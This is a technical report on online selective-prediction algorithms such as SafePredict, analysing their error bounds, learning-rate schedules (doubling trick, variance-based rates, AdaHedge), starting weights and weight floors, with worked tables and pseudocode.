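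Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, prove an error guarantee for individual runs of a system that decides whether a language model should answer a question or say "I don't know". The system uses exponential weights to choose among confidence thresholds. The bound on a run's realised error rate holds with whatever probability the user picks, such as 95 percent.

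The bound is weak on short streams. Suppose the system chooses among 1,000 thresholds and answers half of 30,000 questions. With 95 percent probability, the theorem guarantees only that the excess error rate is at most about 0.14. The bound also has the same weakness as the standard regret bound, because the allowed number of excess errors grows with the length of the whole stream. The bound on the error rate divides by the share of questions answered, so it becomes very large when that share is small.

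### Bad periods and hard groups

The SafePredict bound holds at every point in the stream, but it applies to the average since round 1, so a long good period can offset a later burst of errors. Suppose the target ε is 0.05, the predictor's weight w_P starts at 0.5, and the predictor makes 200 errors in its first 10,000 predictions, 300 fewer than the target allows. If it then breaks down and gets every case wrong, w_P takes 316 consecutive errors to fall back to 0.5, and the system releases almost all of those wrong predictions. By then the predictor has made 516 errors in 10,316 rounds, which is still 5.0 percent.

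The count of 316 is the same for any η. The same proof can start at a later round, with the default's weight in that round replacing its starting weight. After the good period, that weight is so small that the term log(1/w_D)/η equals 300 errors, the surplus the base predictor has built up.

A hospital that must notice a broken scanner within a day needs a separate alarm on recent errors. A ceiling on w_P would also limit the surplus. The adaptive version by Kocak and colleagues allows such a ceiling, but they set it to 1 because they wanted to release as many predictions as possible.

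The average can also hide differences between groups of cases, as in the earlier example of rare scans with a 30 percent error rate. Lee and colleagues found such a difference when they mixed questions from two datasets, the easier TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions, with a target error rate of 10 percent for the whole stream. Among answered questions, the error rate was about 5 to 7 percent on TriviaQA and 16 to 21 percent on Natural Questions, and both rates hardly changed with the proportion of questions from each dataset.

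The overall error rate therefore depended on which dataset dominated. With GPT-5.4 answering 60,000 randomly interleaved questions, it was 7.0 percent when Natural Questions made up a fifth of the stream and 13.8 percent when it made up four fifths. The higher rate misses the target but is consistent with the theorem, which allows a larger excess for a stream of this length. Lee and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers the whole stream, not each dataset. Their system uses the confidence of each answer, unlike basic SafePredict, but error rates still differed widely between datasets.

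### Labels and secret draws

The proof assumes full feedback. If the label never arrives after a refusal, the system can't carry out the update as written, and the guarantee no longer applies. (Methods for missing labels replace the unseen losses with estimates.)

The proof also assumes that whoever sets the labels cannot see the current draw. Suppose an opponent can see it, and makes every released prediction wrong and every withheld prediction right. The base predictor's loss in each round is then 1 with probability w_P and 0 otherwise, so w_P tends to fall when it is above ε and rise when it is below. Over time, the system releases about a fraction ε of the predictions, and every released prediction is wrong, as with the threshold rule.

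The inequality between losses and weights still holds in this case, but its interpretation fails because the product w_P · ℓ is the expected loss from release only if ℓ doesn't depend on the current draw.

Dependence on earlier draws weakens the guarantee less. An adaptive opponent, which Lee and colleagues assume, can make SafePredict's losses and weights differ from run to run, but the inequality holds in each run. The bound therefore still holds for the average number of released errors over all runs, with T* and V* now varying between runs.

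### Refusing almost everything

A system that refuses every case is valid by definition because its T* is zero. Similarly, Lee and colleagues set their system's error rate equal to the target if it never answers. An error rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the efficiency.

An experiment by Kocak and colleagues comes close to this extreme. They ran SafePredict on 10,000 news articles from the Reuters topic-classification dataset, with a target error rate of 5 percent, and scrambled the meaning of the labels every 2,000 articles. The base predictor never reached the target, and SafePredict's expected number of releases was 16.44. The error rate on those releases was far above 5 percent. This does not contradict validity, which concerns the long run and allows a rule to stop predicting.

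The finite-stream bound is weak when T* is this small. Even with the best η, it allows an excess of about 0.39 for 16.44 expected releases. The experiment used a version with a weight floor and a self-adjusting learning rate. The bound for that version is above 1, so it doesn't rule anything out.

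## Choosing the learning rate

The learning rate η determines how far w_P moves on a given amount of evidence, but does not affect which base predictors pass the test. In the odds form, the exponent is η times the predictor's lead, which is the loss the target allows so far minus the actual loss.

### Fast and slow rates compared

The table uses ε = 0.05, losses of 0 or 1 and a starting weight of 0.5. The second and third columns of results are for a predictor with a 2.5 percent error rate and evenly spread errors. The last column is for the alternating opponent described earlier.

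| η | w_P after one error | Rounds to reach w_P = 0.95 | Expected refusals | Released error rate against the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 1,180 | 277 | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 240 | 55 | 5.7% |
| 0.88 | 0.30 | 130 | 32 | 6.3% |

A small η changes the weights slowly, so the system takes longer to start relying on a good predictor and longer to stop relying on a bad one. If the predictor is wrong 25 percent of the time, the system releases about 35 of its predictions at η = 0.1 and about 7 at η = 0.5.

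A large η makes the weights overreact to bad luck. A predictor with a true error rate of 4.5 percent, just good enough for the target, has about an 8 percent chance of making eight or more errors in its first 100 predictions. Exactly eight errors is three more than the target allows, and w_P is then 0.43 at η = 0.1, 0.18 at η = 0.5, and 0.07 at η = 0.88. The largest rate therefore nearly excludes the predictor on weak evidence.

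The excess errors are the expected errors on released predictions beyond ε times the expected number of releases. For a starting weight of 0.5, the error bound limits them to log(2)/η + (1 − ε)²ηV*. The first term accounts for responding slowly, and the second for overreacting.

| η | V* = 1 | V* = 10 | V* = 100 | V* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 16 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 47 | 453 |
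| 0.88 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 80 | 795 |

A fast rate has the better guarantee when w_P quickly settles near 0 or 1, because V* is then small. If w_P stays at intermediate values, V* grows and the slow rate is far better.

### Estimating the refusals of a good predictor

The refusal counts in the first table come from a short calculation. Suppose the predictor's error rate p is below ε and the starting weight is 0.5. On average the log odds of release rise by c = η(ε − p) per round, so after t rounds the probability of refusal is about

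w_D = 1/(1 + e^(ct))

Adding this up over all rounds gives roughly the integral from zero to infinity. The function −log(1 + e^(−ct))/c has 1/(1 + e^(ct)) as its derivative. It equals −log(2)/c at t = 0 and approaches zero as t grows, so

expected refusals ≈ log(2)/(η(ε − p))

Halving η doubles the refusals, and so does halving the margin ε − p. By the same calculation with the roles reversed, a bad predictor gets about log(2)/(η(p − ε)) releases. Each release adds p − ε excess errors on average, for a total of log(2)/η, which is the first term of the error bound.

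The formula treats errors as evenly spread, but random errors sometimes push w_P down early, when it matters most. For the 2.5 percent predictor, this adds only about 10 to 14 refusals at each of the three rates, because its margin below the target is large compared with the random variation in its errors. The effect is much larger when the error rate is close to the target. At η = 0.5 and p = 4.5 percent, the formula gives 277 refusals, but a random-walk calculation gives nearly 1,000.

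### When refusals stay finite

The finite-refusal proof by Kocak and colleagues also gives a limit on the number of refusals when the predictor's long-run error rate ε′ is below ε. After some round t₀, the running error rate stays below the midpoint between ε′ and ε, and from then on w_D is at most its starting odds times e^(−ηt(ε − ε′)/2). With a starting weight of 0.5, the total is at most

t₀ + 1/(1 − e^(−η(ε − ε′)/2))

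This is constant for a fixed η. For small η, the fraction is close to 2/(η(ε − ε′)), so it grows like 1/η, as the estimate above does.

The theorem requires that ηT grow without limit, which allows learning rates far smaller than the 1/√T considered earlier. For example, η = T^(−0.9) meets the condition because ηT is then T^0.1. But in 50,000 rounds the log odds of the 2.5 percent predictor rise by only 0.07, and the system refuses about 49 percent of cases. The share of refusals goes to zero as T grows, but getting it below 10 percent takes more than 10²⁴ rounds. For the total number of refusals to stay finite, η has to stay above some positive number, or at least fall in a way that doesn't depend on a T chosen in advance.

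The second option works because a rate that falls during the run is still high at the start, when the weights should change most. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2018) compares the two schedules for general exponential weights. One fixes η at 2√(log(N)/T) for the whole run, where N is the number of experts. The other uses 2√(log(N)/t) in round t and recomputes the weights from running totals. If losses are i.i.d. and one expert is better than the others by a constant margin, the falling rate keeps regret below a constant, while the fixed rate can have regret of order √T. In SafePredict, each refusal of a good predictor incurs a loss of ε instead of p, so the regret against that predictor is (ε − p) times the number of refusals, and constant regret means finitely many refusals.

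Their theorem is for three or more experts, but the calculation is easy for two. With the falling rate, the log odds after t rounds are a√t, where a = 2√(log 2) · (ε − p). The refusals then add up to about π²/(6a²).

| Schedule, for a predictor with 2.5% errors | Refusals in 50,000 rounds | Refusals in 5 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2√(log(2)/T) throughout | 3,700 | 37,000 |
| 2√(log(2)/t) in round t | 950 | 950 |
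| 0.5 throughout | 55 | 55 |

With the falling rate, the system still refuses many more cases than with a fixed rate of 0.5, and the total number of refusals grows with the square of 1/(ε − p). In exchange, the error rate cannot stay above the target on a long stream if the system keeps releasing a constant share of predictions.

If the expected number of refusals is finite, the actual number is finite with probability 1. Kocak and colleagues also infer that there is a fixed number T₀ which the refusals almost surely never exceed. This is too strong, because w_D never reaches exactly zero, so any particular number of refusals has some chance of occurring.

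### The ideal rate

With a starting weight of 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the rate that minimizes the error bound is 0.88/√V*. That is 0.88 for V* = 1, 0.28 for V* = 10, and 0.09 for V* = 100.

The first of two problems with using this formula is that V* is unknown at the start and depends on η. For a good predictor with evenly spread errors, V* is about 1/(2η(ε − p)), so a smaller η produces a larger V*, for which the formula gives a smaller η. For the 2.5 percent predictor, η ≈ 0.04 and V* ≈ 520 satisfy both formulas.

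The second problem is that the "ideal" learning rate is ideal only for the bound. At η ≈ 0.04, the mixture refuses about 720 times with the 2.5 percent predictor, compared with 55 times at η = 0.5, and the released error rate is 2.5 percent either way. The extra refusals protect against a loss sequence that did not occur.

### The doubling trick

Kocak and colleagues deal with the unknown V* by guessing it and doubling the guess whenever it turns out to be too small. This is a standard device in online learning. The program starts with a guess of 1, adds up w_P · w_D as it goes, and starts again with a lower rate once the sum exceeds the guess:

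```
choose ε and a starting weight w_start
w_P = w_start;  guess = 1;  used = 0
η = sqrt(log(1 / (1 − w_start))) / (1 − ε)
for each round:
    release the prediction with probability w_P, otherwise refuse
    observe the loss ℓ and update w_P using η
    used = used + w_P · (1 − w_P)
    if used > guess:
        guess = 2 · guess
        η = η / sqrt(2)
        w_P = w_start
        used = 0
```

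Like this report, the paper's text starts with a guess of 1, which makes the first rate 0.88. The paper's pseudocode starts with 2, which makes the first rate 0.62. The choice makes little difference because a guess of 1 lasts only about five rounds when w_P is near 0.5.

Each block between resets has its own error bound, proportional to the square root of its guess. The guesses double, so each term is √2 times the one before, and the last term dominates the sum. The total is at most √2/(√2 − 1), or about 3.4, times the bound for the ideal rate. (The last block is usually incomplete, so strictly the proof needs V* + 2 in place of V*.)

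Every time the guess doubles, the reset returns w_P to its starting value, even if it had reached 0.99, and the algorithm loses what the weights had learned. For the 2.5 percent predictor, a full climb from 0.5 towards 1 at the first rate would add about 23 to V*, but the guess is only 1, so the reset comes long before the climb is complete. The same happens in the following blocks.

The resets eventually stop because doubling the guess doubles the allowance but lowers η by a factor of √2, so the amount a full climb needs grows only by √2. With evenly spread errors, the allowance becomes large enough after nine or ten resets. By then the system has refused well over 800 cases, and the final climb brings the total to between 1,500 and 2,500. The range is wide because small differences decide whether the tenth reset happens. If it does, it comes when w_P is above 0.99 and causes about 1,000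 more refusals.

The simulated stream with 2.5 percent errors described earlier had about 750 refusals in 50,000 rounds, fewer than the even-spacing estimate but more than ten times as many as a fixed η of 0.5 would produce. The resets also cause more of a bad predictor's predictions to be released, because each reset raises w_P back to 0.5. In the simulation with a 10 percent error rate, the system released about 350 predictions, compared with the 30 or 40 it would have released with a fixed η of 0.5.

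For a good predictor, the resets stop, so η stops falling and the number of refusals is finite. Kocak and colleagues argue instead in a 2017 preprint that ηT still grows without limit, but this is not enough on its own. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that if a program restarts at fixed times, such as rounds 2, 4, 8 and 16, regret grows like √T, because the restarts never end and an excellent expert has to regain its weight after each one.

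### Rates that follow the observed losses

A program can avoid resets by lowering η a little each round. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2007), in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, base the rate on the variance of the experts' losses in earlier rounds. Kocak and colleagues give a version for SafePredict. In each round, the program

1. adds up w_P · w_D · (ℓ − ε)² over all earlier rounds and calls the sum V,
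2. sets η to 0.894/√V or to 0.5, whichever is smaller,
3. computes the odds of release as e^(η × lead), using the predictor's whole record.

Step 3 matters because the theorem by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues is for weights computed from running totals. It doesn't cover the round-by-round update, which gives different weights when η changes. The theorem also assumes equal starting weights, although Kocak and colleagues state their version for any starting weight.

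V uses the actual squared differences, where the error bound uses (1 − ε)² in their place. A correct prediction therefore adds very little to V, while the doubling trick counts correct and wrong predictions alike. This makes a large difference for a good predictor, because most of its predictions are correct. With evenly spread errors at 2.5 percent, V reaches only about 1 during the entire climb. η stays at its cap of 0.5 until V exceeds 3.2, so the system refuses about 55 cases, as it would with a fixed rate of 0.5.

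Against the alternating opponent, V keeps growing, so the method, which is fast when the losses are easy, slows down. The learning rate falls below its cap after about 270 rounds and is near 0.06 after 20,000, so the released error rate moves towards 5 percent instead of staying at 5.7.

Kocak and colleagues nevertheless use the doubling trick in their main algorithm, because it simplifies the analysis of the version with a weight floor. Their experiments vary the floor but not the rule for η, so this report compares the two methods by calculation. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) uses the variance-based rate to combine temperature forecasts, instead of running several copies of the algorithm with different fixed rates and following the one with the lowest loss so far.

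### AdaHedge

AdaHedge, from de Rooij and colleagues, replaces the variance with the mixability gap. The proof of the error bound only estimates the sum of these gaps, but a program can calculate it exactly after every round. AdaHedge sets η to log(N) divided by that sum, which keeps the two parts of the regret bound in balance. For the predictor and the refusing default, it looks like this:

```
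lead = 0;  gap = 0
for each round:
    if gap = 0:  w_P = 0.5
    otherwise:   η = log(2) / gap
                 w_P = 1 / (1 + exp(−η · lead))
    release the prediction with probability w_P, otherwise refuse
    observe the loss ℓ
    h = w_P · ℓ + (1 − w_P) · ε
    if gap = 0:  m = min(ℓ, ε)
    otherwise:   m = −log(w_P · exp(−η·ℓ) + (1 − w_P) · exp(−η·ε)) / η
    gap = gap + max(0, h − m)
    lead = lead + ε − ℓ
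```

The user chooses only ε. (The max guards against tiny negative values from rounding.) The first few rounds show how boldly the method starts:

| Predictions so far | Sum of gaps | η | w_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | no limit | 0.50 |
| 1 correct | 0.025 | 27.7 | 0.80 |
| 2 correct | 0.029 | 23.8 | 0.92 |
| 2 correct, 1 wrong | 0.795 | 0.87 | 0.32 |

After a single correct prediction, the chance of release is 80 percent. The error guarantee allows this because a few early errors matter little in the long run. The first error produces a large gap, and η drops to a value close to the first rate of the doubling trick. A clinic that wants to see a track record before it releases anything would need a separate trial period.

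AdaHedge's regret is at most 2√(V log N) + (4/3) log N + 2, where V is again the sum of the loss variances. For the pair, the excess errors are therefore at most 1.67√V + 2.9. The next table compares the excess error rates that the guarantees allow, with ε = 0.05, equal starting weights and the largest possible V* for each T*.

| Method | T* = 200 | T* = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal fixed rate | 0.11 | 0.035 |
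| Doubling trick | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Variance-based rate, as Kocak and colleagues state it | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Variance-based rate, original theorem | 0.23 | 0.072 |
| AdaHedge | 0.13 | 0.037 |

AdaHedge comes close to the ideal rate without V* as an input. The two rows for the variance-based rate differ mainly because Kocak and colleagues add a constant of 25 excess errors, while the constant in the original theorem is about 1.9 for two experts.

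De Rooij and colleagues describe a "nasty feedback loop" in AdaHedge. A few hard rounds early on increase the sum of gaps and lower η. The weights then become more even, which makes later gaps larger than they would otherwise be and lowers η further. In one of their experiments, AdaHedge's regret came close to the worst case on data where following the leader had almost none. Their remedy, FlipFlop, alternates between following the leader and AdaHedge, and switches when the gaps accumulated under one become too large relative to those under the other. Its regret is within a constant factor of both the regret of following the leader and AdaHedge's guarantee. In SafePredict, following the leader means releasing every prediction while the lead is positive, so an opponent can make released predictions wrong during those phases. The switching rule limits the damage.

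Other refusal rules can also build on AdaHedge. The algorithm in *Exploiting the Surrogate Gap in Online Multiclass Classification* (van der Hoeven, 2020) uses it to weight a pool of experts and refuses more often when they disagree. Its regret stays below a constant if the loss from a refusal is always at least a fixed margin below half the loss from an error.

### Recent work without a tuned rate

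Some newer methods avoid choosing a single learning rate. Squint (Koolen and van Erven, 2015) averages over many. It gives each expert a weight proportional to the integral of e^(ηR − η²V) over all learning rates η between 0 and ½, where R is the learner's regret against that expert so far and V is the sum of the squared per-round regrets. Rates that suit the data contribute most to the integral.

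Luo (2026) modifies this in *A Short Note on a Variant of the Squint Algorithm* so that all experts share one V, which the program finds each round by a short numerical search. For two experts and 50,000 rounds, the method guarantees at most about 4.9√V + 19 excess errors. This bound is weaker than AdaHedge's, though the two define V differently. The method also accepts unequal starting weights, which is an advantage for SafePredict. The program multiplies each expert's weight by its chosen starting value.

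Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026) present NormalHedge.BH in *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*. It has no learning rate to set, and its bound depends on a similar variance. They designed it for large pools of experts, and its constants are too large for a short stream with a single predictor. Even with zero variance, the bound for a pair of experts allows about 150 excess errors, too many for the bound to be useful over 200 releases.

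Other current work, such as *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026), keeps exponential weights but tunes a separate rate for each expert. Older schedules are also still in use. *From Many Models, One* (2025), on macroeconomic forecasting, describes constant, falling and AdaHedge rates as its options. None of the 2026 bounds improves on AdaHedge's bound for one predictor and a refusing default with equal starting weights.

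### Signs that η is too high or too low

The clearest sign that the learning rate is too low is that w_P stays near the middle even after the record is clear. Suppose the predictor has made 12 errors in 500 rounds. The target was at most 25, and chance would usually move the count by about 5 either way, so being 13 below the target is good evidence that the predictor meets it. At η = 0.5, w_P is above 0.99, but at η = 0.1 it is only 0.79, and the system still refuses one case in five. With a bad predictor, the sign of a low rate is a long run of released errors at the start.

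When η is too high, w_P swings widely while the predictor's error rate over longer stretches hardly changes. Repeated swings from above 0.8 to below 0.2 and back suggest that the system is responding to ordinary clusters of errors. But such swings may be right if the error rate is changing, so it helps to check the error rate over a few hundred rounds before lowering η.

With full feedback, a user can also compare the error rates of released and withheld predictions. If the predictor's error rate is constant, the two should be about equal. If released predictions have been wrong more often over a long period, the predictor tends to err when w_P is high. Against the alternating opponent at η = 0.5, the rates are 5.7 percent for released predictions and 4.5 percent for withheld ones. A lower η narrows that difference.

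A log of past losses is enough to test other rates. The user can recompute w_P for, say, η = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and add up the expected releases and released errors for each. This works only if releasing a prediction does not affect later cases or labels. It would fail, for example, if operators rerouted traffic after a congestion forecast. The rate that did best on the log also may not do best on the next stream, especially if the log contains no bad periods.

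## Choosing the starting weight and the weight floor

The learning rate determines how fast w_P moves, but the user also has to decide where it starts and how low it can fall. The starting weight matters mostly in the first few hundred rounds, while the floor matters each time the base predictor recovers from a period of poor predictions.

### The starting weight

The starting weight affects the error bound only through the term log(1/w_D,1)/η, where w_D,1 is the default's starting weight. A larger w_D,1 shrinks this term and tightens the bound, but it also delays predictions, because the base predictor starts with less weight and must gain more.

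The calculation that gave the number of refusals for a starting weight of 0.5 works for any other value. If w_P starts at w_P,1 and the predictor's error rate p is below ε,

expected refusals ≈ log(1/w_P,1)/(η(ε − p))

For a bad predictor, the expected number of releases becomes log(1/w_D,1)/(η(p − ε)). The table uses ε = 0.05, η = 0.5 and evenly spread errors.

| Starting weight | Refusals of a predictor with 2.5% errors | Releases of a predictor with 25% errors | First term of the bound, in excess errors |
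|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 368 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 184 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 23 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 46 | 9.2 |

Lowering the predictor's starting weight from 0.5 to 0.1 adds about 130 refusals if the predictor is good and prevents about six releases if it is bad. That may be a good trade for a clinic with an untested model, but neither difference matters much over a stream of 50,000 cases.

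The gain in the guarantee is larger, but it assumes a smaller η as well. With 200 expected releases and the largest possible V*, lowering the starting weight from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the allowed excess error rate from 0.11 to 0.044. Each figure uses the η that minimizes its own bound, so η falls from 0.062 to 0.024. Lowering both the starting weight and η raises the number of refusals for the predictor with 2.5 percent errors from 450 to about 3,800.

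The doubling trick makes a low starting weight even worse, because each reset returns w_P to its starting value and it has to rise again. With the doubling trick, a starting weight above about 0.96 is also a problem, because it puts the first learning rate, √(log(1/w_D,1))/(1 − ε), outside the range that the proof covers. Kocak and colleagues start at 0.5 in all their experiments.

A starting weight can also be read as an imaginary track record. Starting at 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. At η = 0.5, a predictor that started at 0.5 would have those odds after making 4.4 more errors than the target allows, and it would need 88 correct predictions to return to even odds. At η = 0.1, the same starting weight is equivalent to 22 excess errors and takes 440 correct predictions to offset, so a user who lowers η should usually also move the starting weight closer to 0.5.

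If the error rate has to hold for live predictions alone, the predictor's record on a labelled trial is better used to decide whether to deploy it than to set its starting weight. Suppose the predictor made 10 errors on 400 trial cases, when the target would have allowed 20. At η = 0.5, carrying this lead over gives starting odds of e^5, or a starting weight of 0.993. The first term of the bound is then 10 excess errors, so the surplus from cases where nobody relied on the predictor becomes an allowance for errors on cases where somebody does.

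### Why recovery takes so long without a floor

Many base predictors keep learning while they run and make most of their errors early. Others fail when the data change and improve after retraining. In both cases, w_P depends on the whole record, so past errors still affect it after the predictor improves.

Suppose the predictor's error rate is 3ε for some time and then drops to ε/2. At first, its errors exceed the target by 2ε per round on average. After the drop, they are below the target by ε/2 per round, so w_P takes four times as long to return to its earlier value as it took to fall. With ε = 0.05, 1,000 rounds at the higher rate produce 150 errors, 100 more than the target allows, and the predictor needs 4,000 rounds at the lower rate to offset them. Changing η does not shorten the recovery, because it scales both per-round changes equally.

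The preprint by Kocak and colleagues uses one of these error rates for each half of a stream. An ideal rule would refuse everything in the first half and release everything in the second. But w_P is only about e^(−0.75ηεT) at the end of the stream. For η = 0.5 and 2,000 rounds, that is 5 × 10^(−17), even though the predictor has been good for the last 1,000 rounds.

The guarantee does not require this wait. If w_P is 0.5 when the 1,000-round spell begins, it falls so quickly that the system releases only about 14 predictions during the spell, about two of them wrong. The guarantee covers only released predictions, so it excludes the other 148 errors. They delay the recovery only because the update counts every loss.

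The same thing happens with exponential weights in general. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* notes that an expert whose weight has become very small regains it only gradually, even after becoming the best in the pool. The doubling trick doesn't solve the problem either, because the sum of w_P · w_D, which triggers its resets, hardly grows while w_P is near zero.

### The floor update

The remedy in SafePredict is to move a small share α of the default's weight to the base predictor after every update:

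new w_P = α + (1 − α) · w_P · e^(−ηℓ) / (w_P · e^(−ηℓ) + w_D · e^(−ηε))

In the program, this takes one extra line after the ordinary update:

```
w_P = a / (a + b)
w_P = w_P + α · (1 − w_P)
```

After the first update, w_P is never below α. The transfer happens in every round, not only when w_P drops too low. During a long run of poor predictions, w_P settles where the transfer balances the losses, at about α/(η(p − ε)) if errors are evenly spread. With α = 0.0001, η = 0.5 and an error rate of 15 percent, this is 0.002, twenty times the floor. Without the floor, w_P would be about 10^(−22) after 1,000 such rounds.

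When w_P is near 1, the transfer has almost no effect because the default has hardly any weight left. So w_P can still approach 1, and the total refusals of a predictor that stays below the target are still finite.

### Origin in fixed share

The idea comes from the fixed-share algorithm, which Herbster and Warmuth (1998) designed in *Tracking the Best Expert* for streams where the best expert changes over time. They compare the learner with the best expert in each segment of the stream, instead of the best single expert overall. For n experts and k changes in ℓ rounds, the learner's extra loss is of the order of k log n + k log(ℓ/k). The learner does not need to know when the changes occur, and it still keeps only one weight per expert.

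Fixed share performs the exponential-weights update and then replaces each weight w with α/N + (1 − α)w, where N is the number of experts. The method is still in use. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) combines inflation forecasts with a version for delayed outcomes, and *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) relies on the sharing step to recover after a regime change.

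With two experts, ordinary fixed share would keep w_P between α/2 and 1 − α/2. Kocak and colleagues use only the floor, and their error bound does not depend on the ceiling.

A ceiling on w_P would still make the system react faster to a sudden failure. In the earlier example, where the predictor breaks down after 10,000 good rounds, w_P took 316 consecutive errors to fall to 0.5. Suppose the system also moves 0.0001 of the predictor's weight to the default in each round. After a long period with 2.5 percent errors and η = 0.5, w_P then levels off near 0.992, and about ten errors in a row bring it down to 0.5. The system also permanently refuses about 0.8 percent of a good predictor's cases, which seems a small loss for a hospital worried about sudden failures.

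### The floor as a choice among switching times

With the transfer, the algorithm is still exponential weights, applied to a much larger set of experts, so the error bound carries over almost unchanged.

Imagine one expert for every possible sequence of releases and refusals over the whole stream. With T rounds, there are 2^T of them. In each round, an expert incurs the base predictor's loss if its sequence has a release there, and ε if it has a refusal. The starting weight of a sequence is a product of probabilities:

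- The first entry is a release with probability w_P,1 and a refusal with probability w_D,1.
- A refusal is followed by a release with probability α and by another refusal with probability 1 − α.
- A release is always followed by another release, if there is no ceiling.

Because of the last rule, only T + 1 sequences have any weight. Each refuses up to some point and releases from then on, apart from the one that refuses throughout. For three rounds, a starting weight of 0.5 and an unrealistically large α of 0.1, they are:

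| Sequence | Starting weight |
|---|---|
| release, release, release | 0.5 |
| refuse, release, release | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| refuse, refuse, release | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 |
| refuse, refuse, refuse | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 |

Suppose the first prediction is wrong, with ε = 0.05 and η = 0.5. The first sequence's weight is multiplied by e^(−0.5), giving 0.303. The other three have a refusal in round 1, so their weights are multiplied by e^(−0.025), giving 0.049, 0.044 and 0.395. The first two sequences have a release in round 2, and their share of the total weight, 0.791, is (0.303 + 0.049)/0.791 = 0.445. The floor update gives the same number. The ordinary update lowers w_P from 0.5 to 0.383, and the floor then raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.383 = 0.445.

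Kocak and colleagues prove by induction that the two calculations agree in every round. Their proof combines the weights of all sequences that have the same entry in the current round. How that combined weight divides between release and refusal in the next round depends only on the current entry, so two numbers can represent all the sequences. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) credits Vovk with first recognizing, in 1999, that fixed share is exponential weights over sequences of experts. Combining weights this way works whenever the starting weights form a Markov chain, meaning that each entry's probability depends only on the previous entry.

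The list of sequences also explains how recovery works. A sequence that starts releasing in round 5,001 incurs only the default's loss in the first 5,000 rounds, whatever the base predictor did. If the predictor becomes good in round 5,001, its earlier errors don't count toward this sequence's loss, so the sequence soon outweighs both those that started earlier and the one that never starts.

*A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) derives fixed share in two other ways. One adds virtual experts that stay inactive until a given round and then copy a real expert. The other starts a new copy of the whole algorithm in every round and mixes the copies. Both give fixed share with a switching rate that may change over time. The paper also measures regret over every interval of the stream and shows that some version of fixed share matches or beats the worst-case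 guarantees of any other algorithm. The proof uses the mix loss and two-way sharing, so the optimality result does not transfer directly to SafePredict's one-way floor.

### Recovery times with a floor

If w_P is at least α when the predictor becomes good, the odds of release are at least about α. They then grow by a factor of e^(η(ε − p)) per round on average, so they reach 1 after about

log(1/α)/(η(ε − p)) rounds

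With the floor, recovery time no longer depends on the length of the bad spell. In the corresponding lemma, Kocak and colleagues show that n rounds into the good period, the probability of refusal is at most about (1/α) · e^(−nη(ε − p)). With α = 0.0001 and p = 0.025, the estimated recovery time is about 3,700 rounds at η = 0.1 and 740 at η = 0.5. Without a floor, recovery took 4,000 rounds after the 1,000-round spell, so the improvement at η = 0.1 seems slight. But after a 10,000-round spell, recovery without a floor would take 40,000 rounds.

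The estimate is pessimistic because it ignores the weight transferred to w_P during the recovery. Let c = η(ε − p). In each round, w_P rises on average by about (1 − w_P)(α + c · w_P), where the α term comes from the transfer and the c · w_P term from the ordinary update. Rising from α to 0.5 therefore takes about log(2 + c/α)/(c + α) rounds. The table compares this result with the earlier estimate for p = 0.025.

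| Floor α | η = 0.1, simple estimate | η = 0.1, with later transfers | η = 0.5, simple estimate | η = 0.5, with later transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 4,330 | 1,920 | 870 | 510 |
| 0.0001 | 3,680 | 1,270 | 740 | 380 |
| 0.0002 | 3,410 | 990 | 680 | 330 |

At η = 0.5, making the floor ten times higher shortens the recovery by only about a third. The learning rate has a much larger effect, and so does how far the predictor's error rate is below the target. With η = 0.5 and α = 0.0001, a predictor that recovers to a 4.5 percent error rate needs about 1,270 rounds, more than three times as many as one that recovers to 2.5 percent.

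The floor helps in the same way after a poor start. A predictor that gets half of its first 100 predictions wrong has made 45 more errors than the target allows. If its error rate then drops to 2.5 percent, it needs 1,800 rounds to recover without a floor, and fewer than 400 with a floor, using α = 0.0001 and η = 0.5. After so many errors, the choice between a cautious and a generous starting weight makes almost no difference.

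### What the floor costs

The proof of the error bound compares the mixture with an expert that always refuses. In the list of sequences, that expert starts with weight w_D,1 · (1 − α)^(T − 1) instead of w_D,1. For small α, its logarithm is lower by about αT, so the bound becomes

L*/T* − ε ≤ [(log(1/w_D,1) + αT)/η + (1 − ε)²ηV*] / T*

The new term αT/η is roughly the number of excess errors over T rounds with a bad predictor. While the predictor is bad, w_P stays near α/(η(p − ε)), and each release adds p − ε excess errors on average. Multiplying these gives α/η excess errors per round, however bad the predictor is. With α = 0.0001 and η = 0.5, that is one excess error in every 5,000 bad rounds, or ten over a stream of 50,000 rounds if the predictor never improves. The actual number is somewhat higher because random errors come in clusters.

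If α stays fixed as the stream gets longer, the extra term grows in proportion to T and the method is no longer valid. For example, if a predictor has a constant 10 percent error rate, the system keeps releasing at least a fraction α of its predictions, so T* grows without limit while the released error rate stays at 10 percent. Kocak and colleagues therefore set α = k/T for a constant k, which keeps the extra term at about k/η for a stream of any length.

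The next table shows how k affects the bound with the best η, for a starting weight of 0.5 and ε = 0.05. The last column gives the doubling trick's initial learning rate if its first guess for V* is 1.

| k | log(1/w_D,1) + αT | Excess bound compared with no floor | First learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.0 times | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.69 | 1.6 times | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5.69 | 2.9 times | 2.5 |
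| 10 | 10.69 | 3.9 times | 3.4 |

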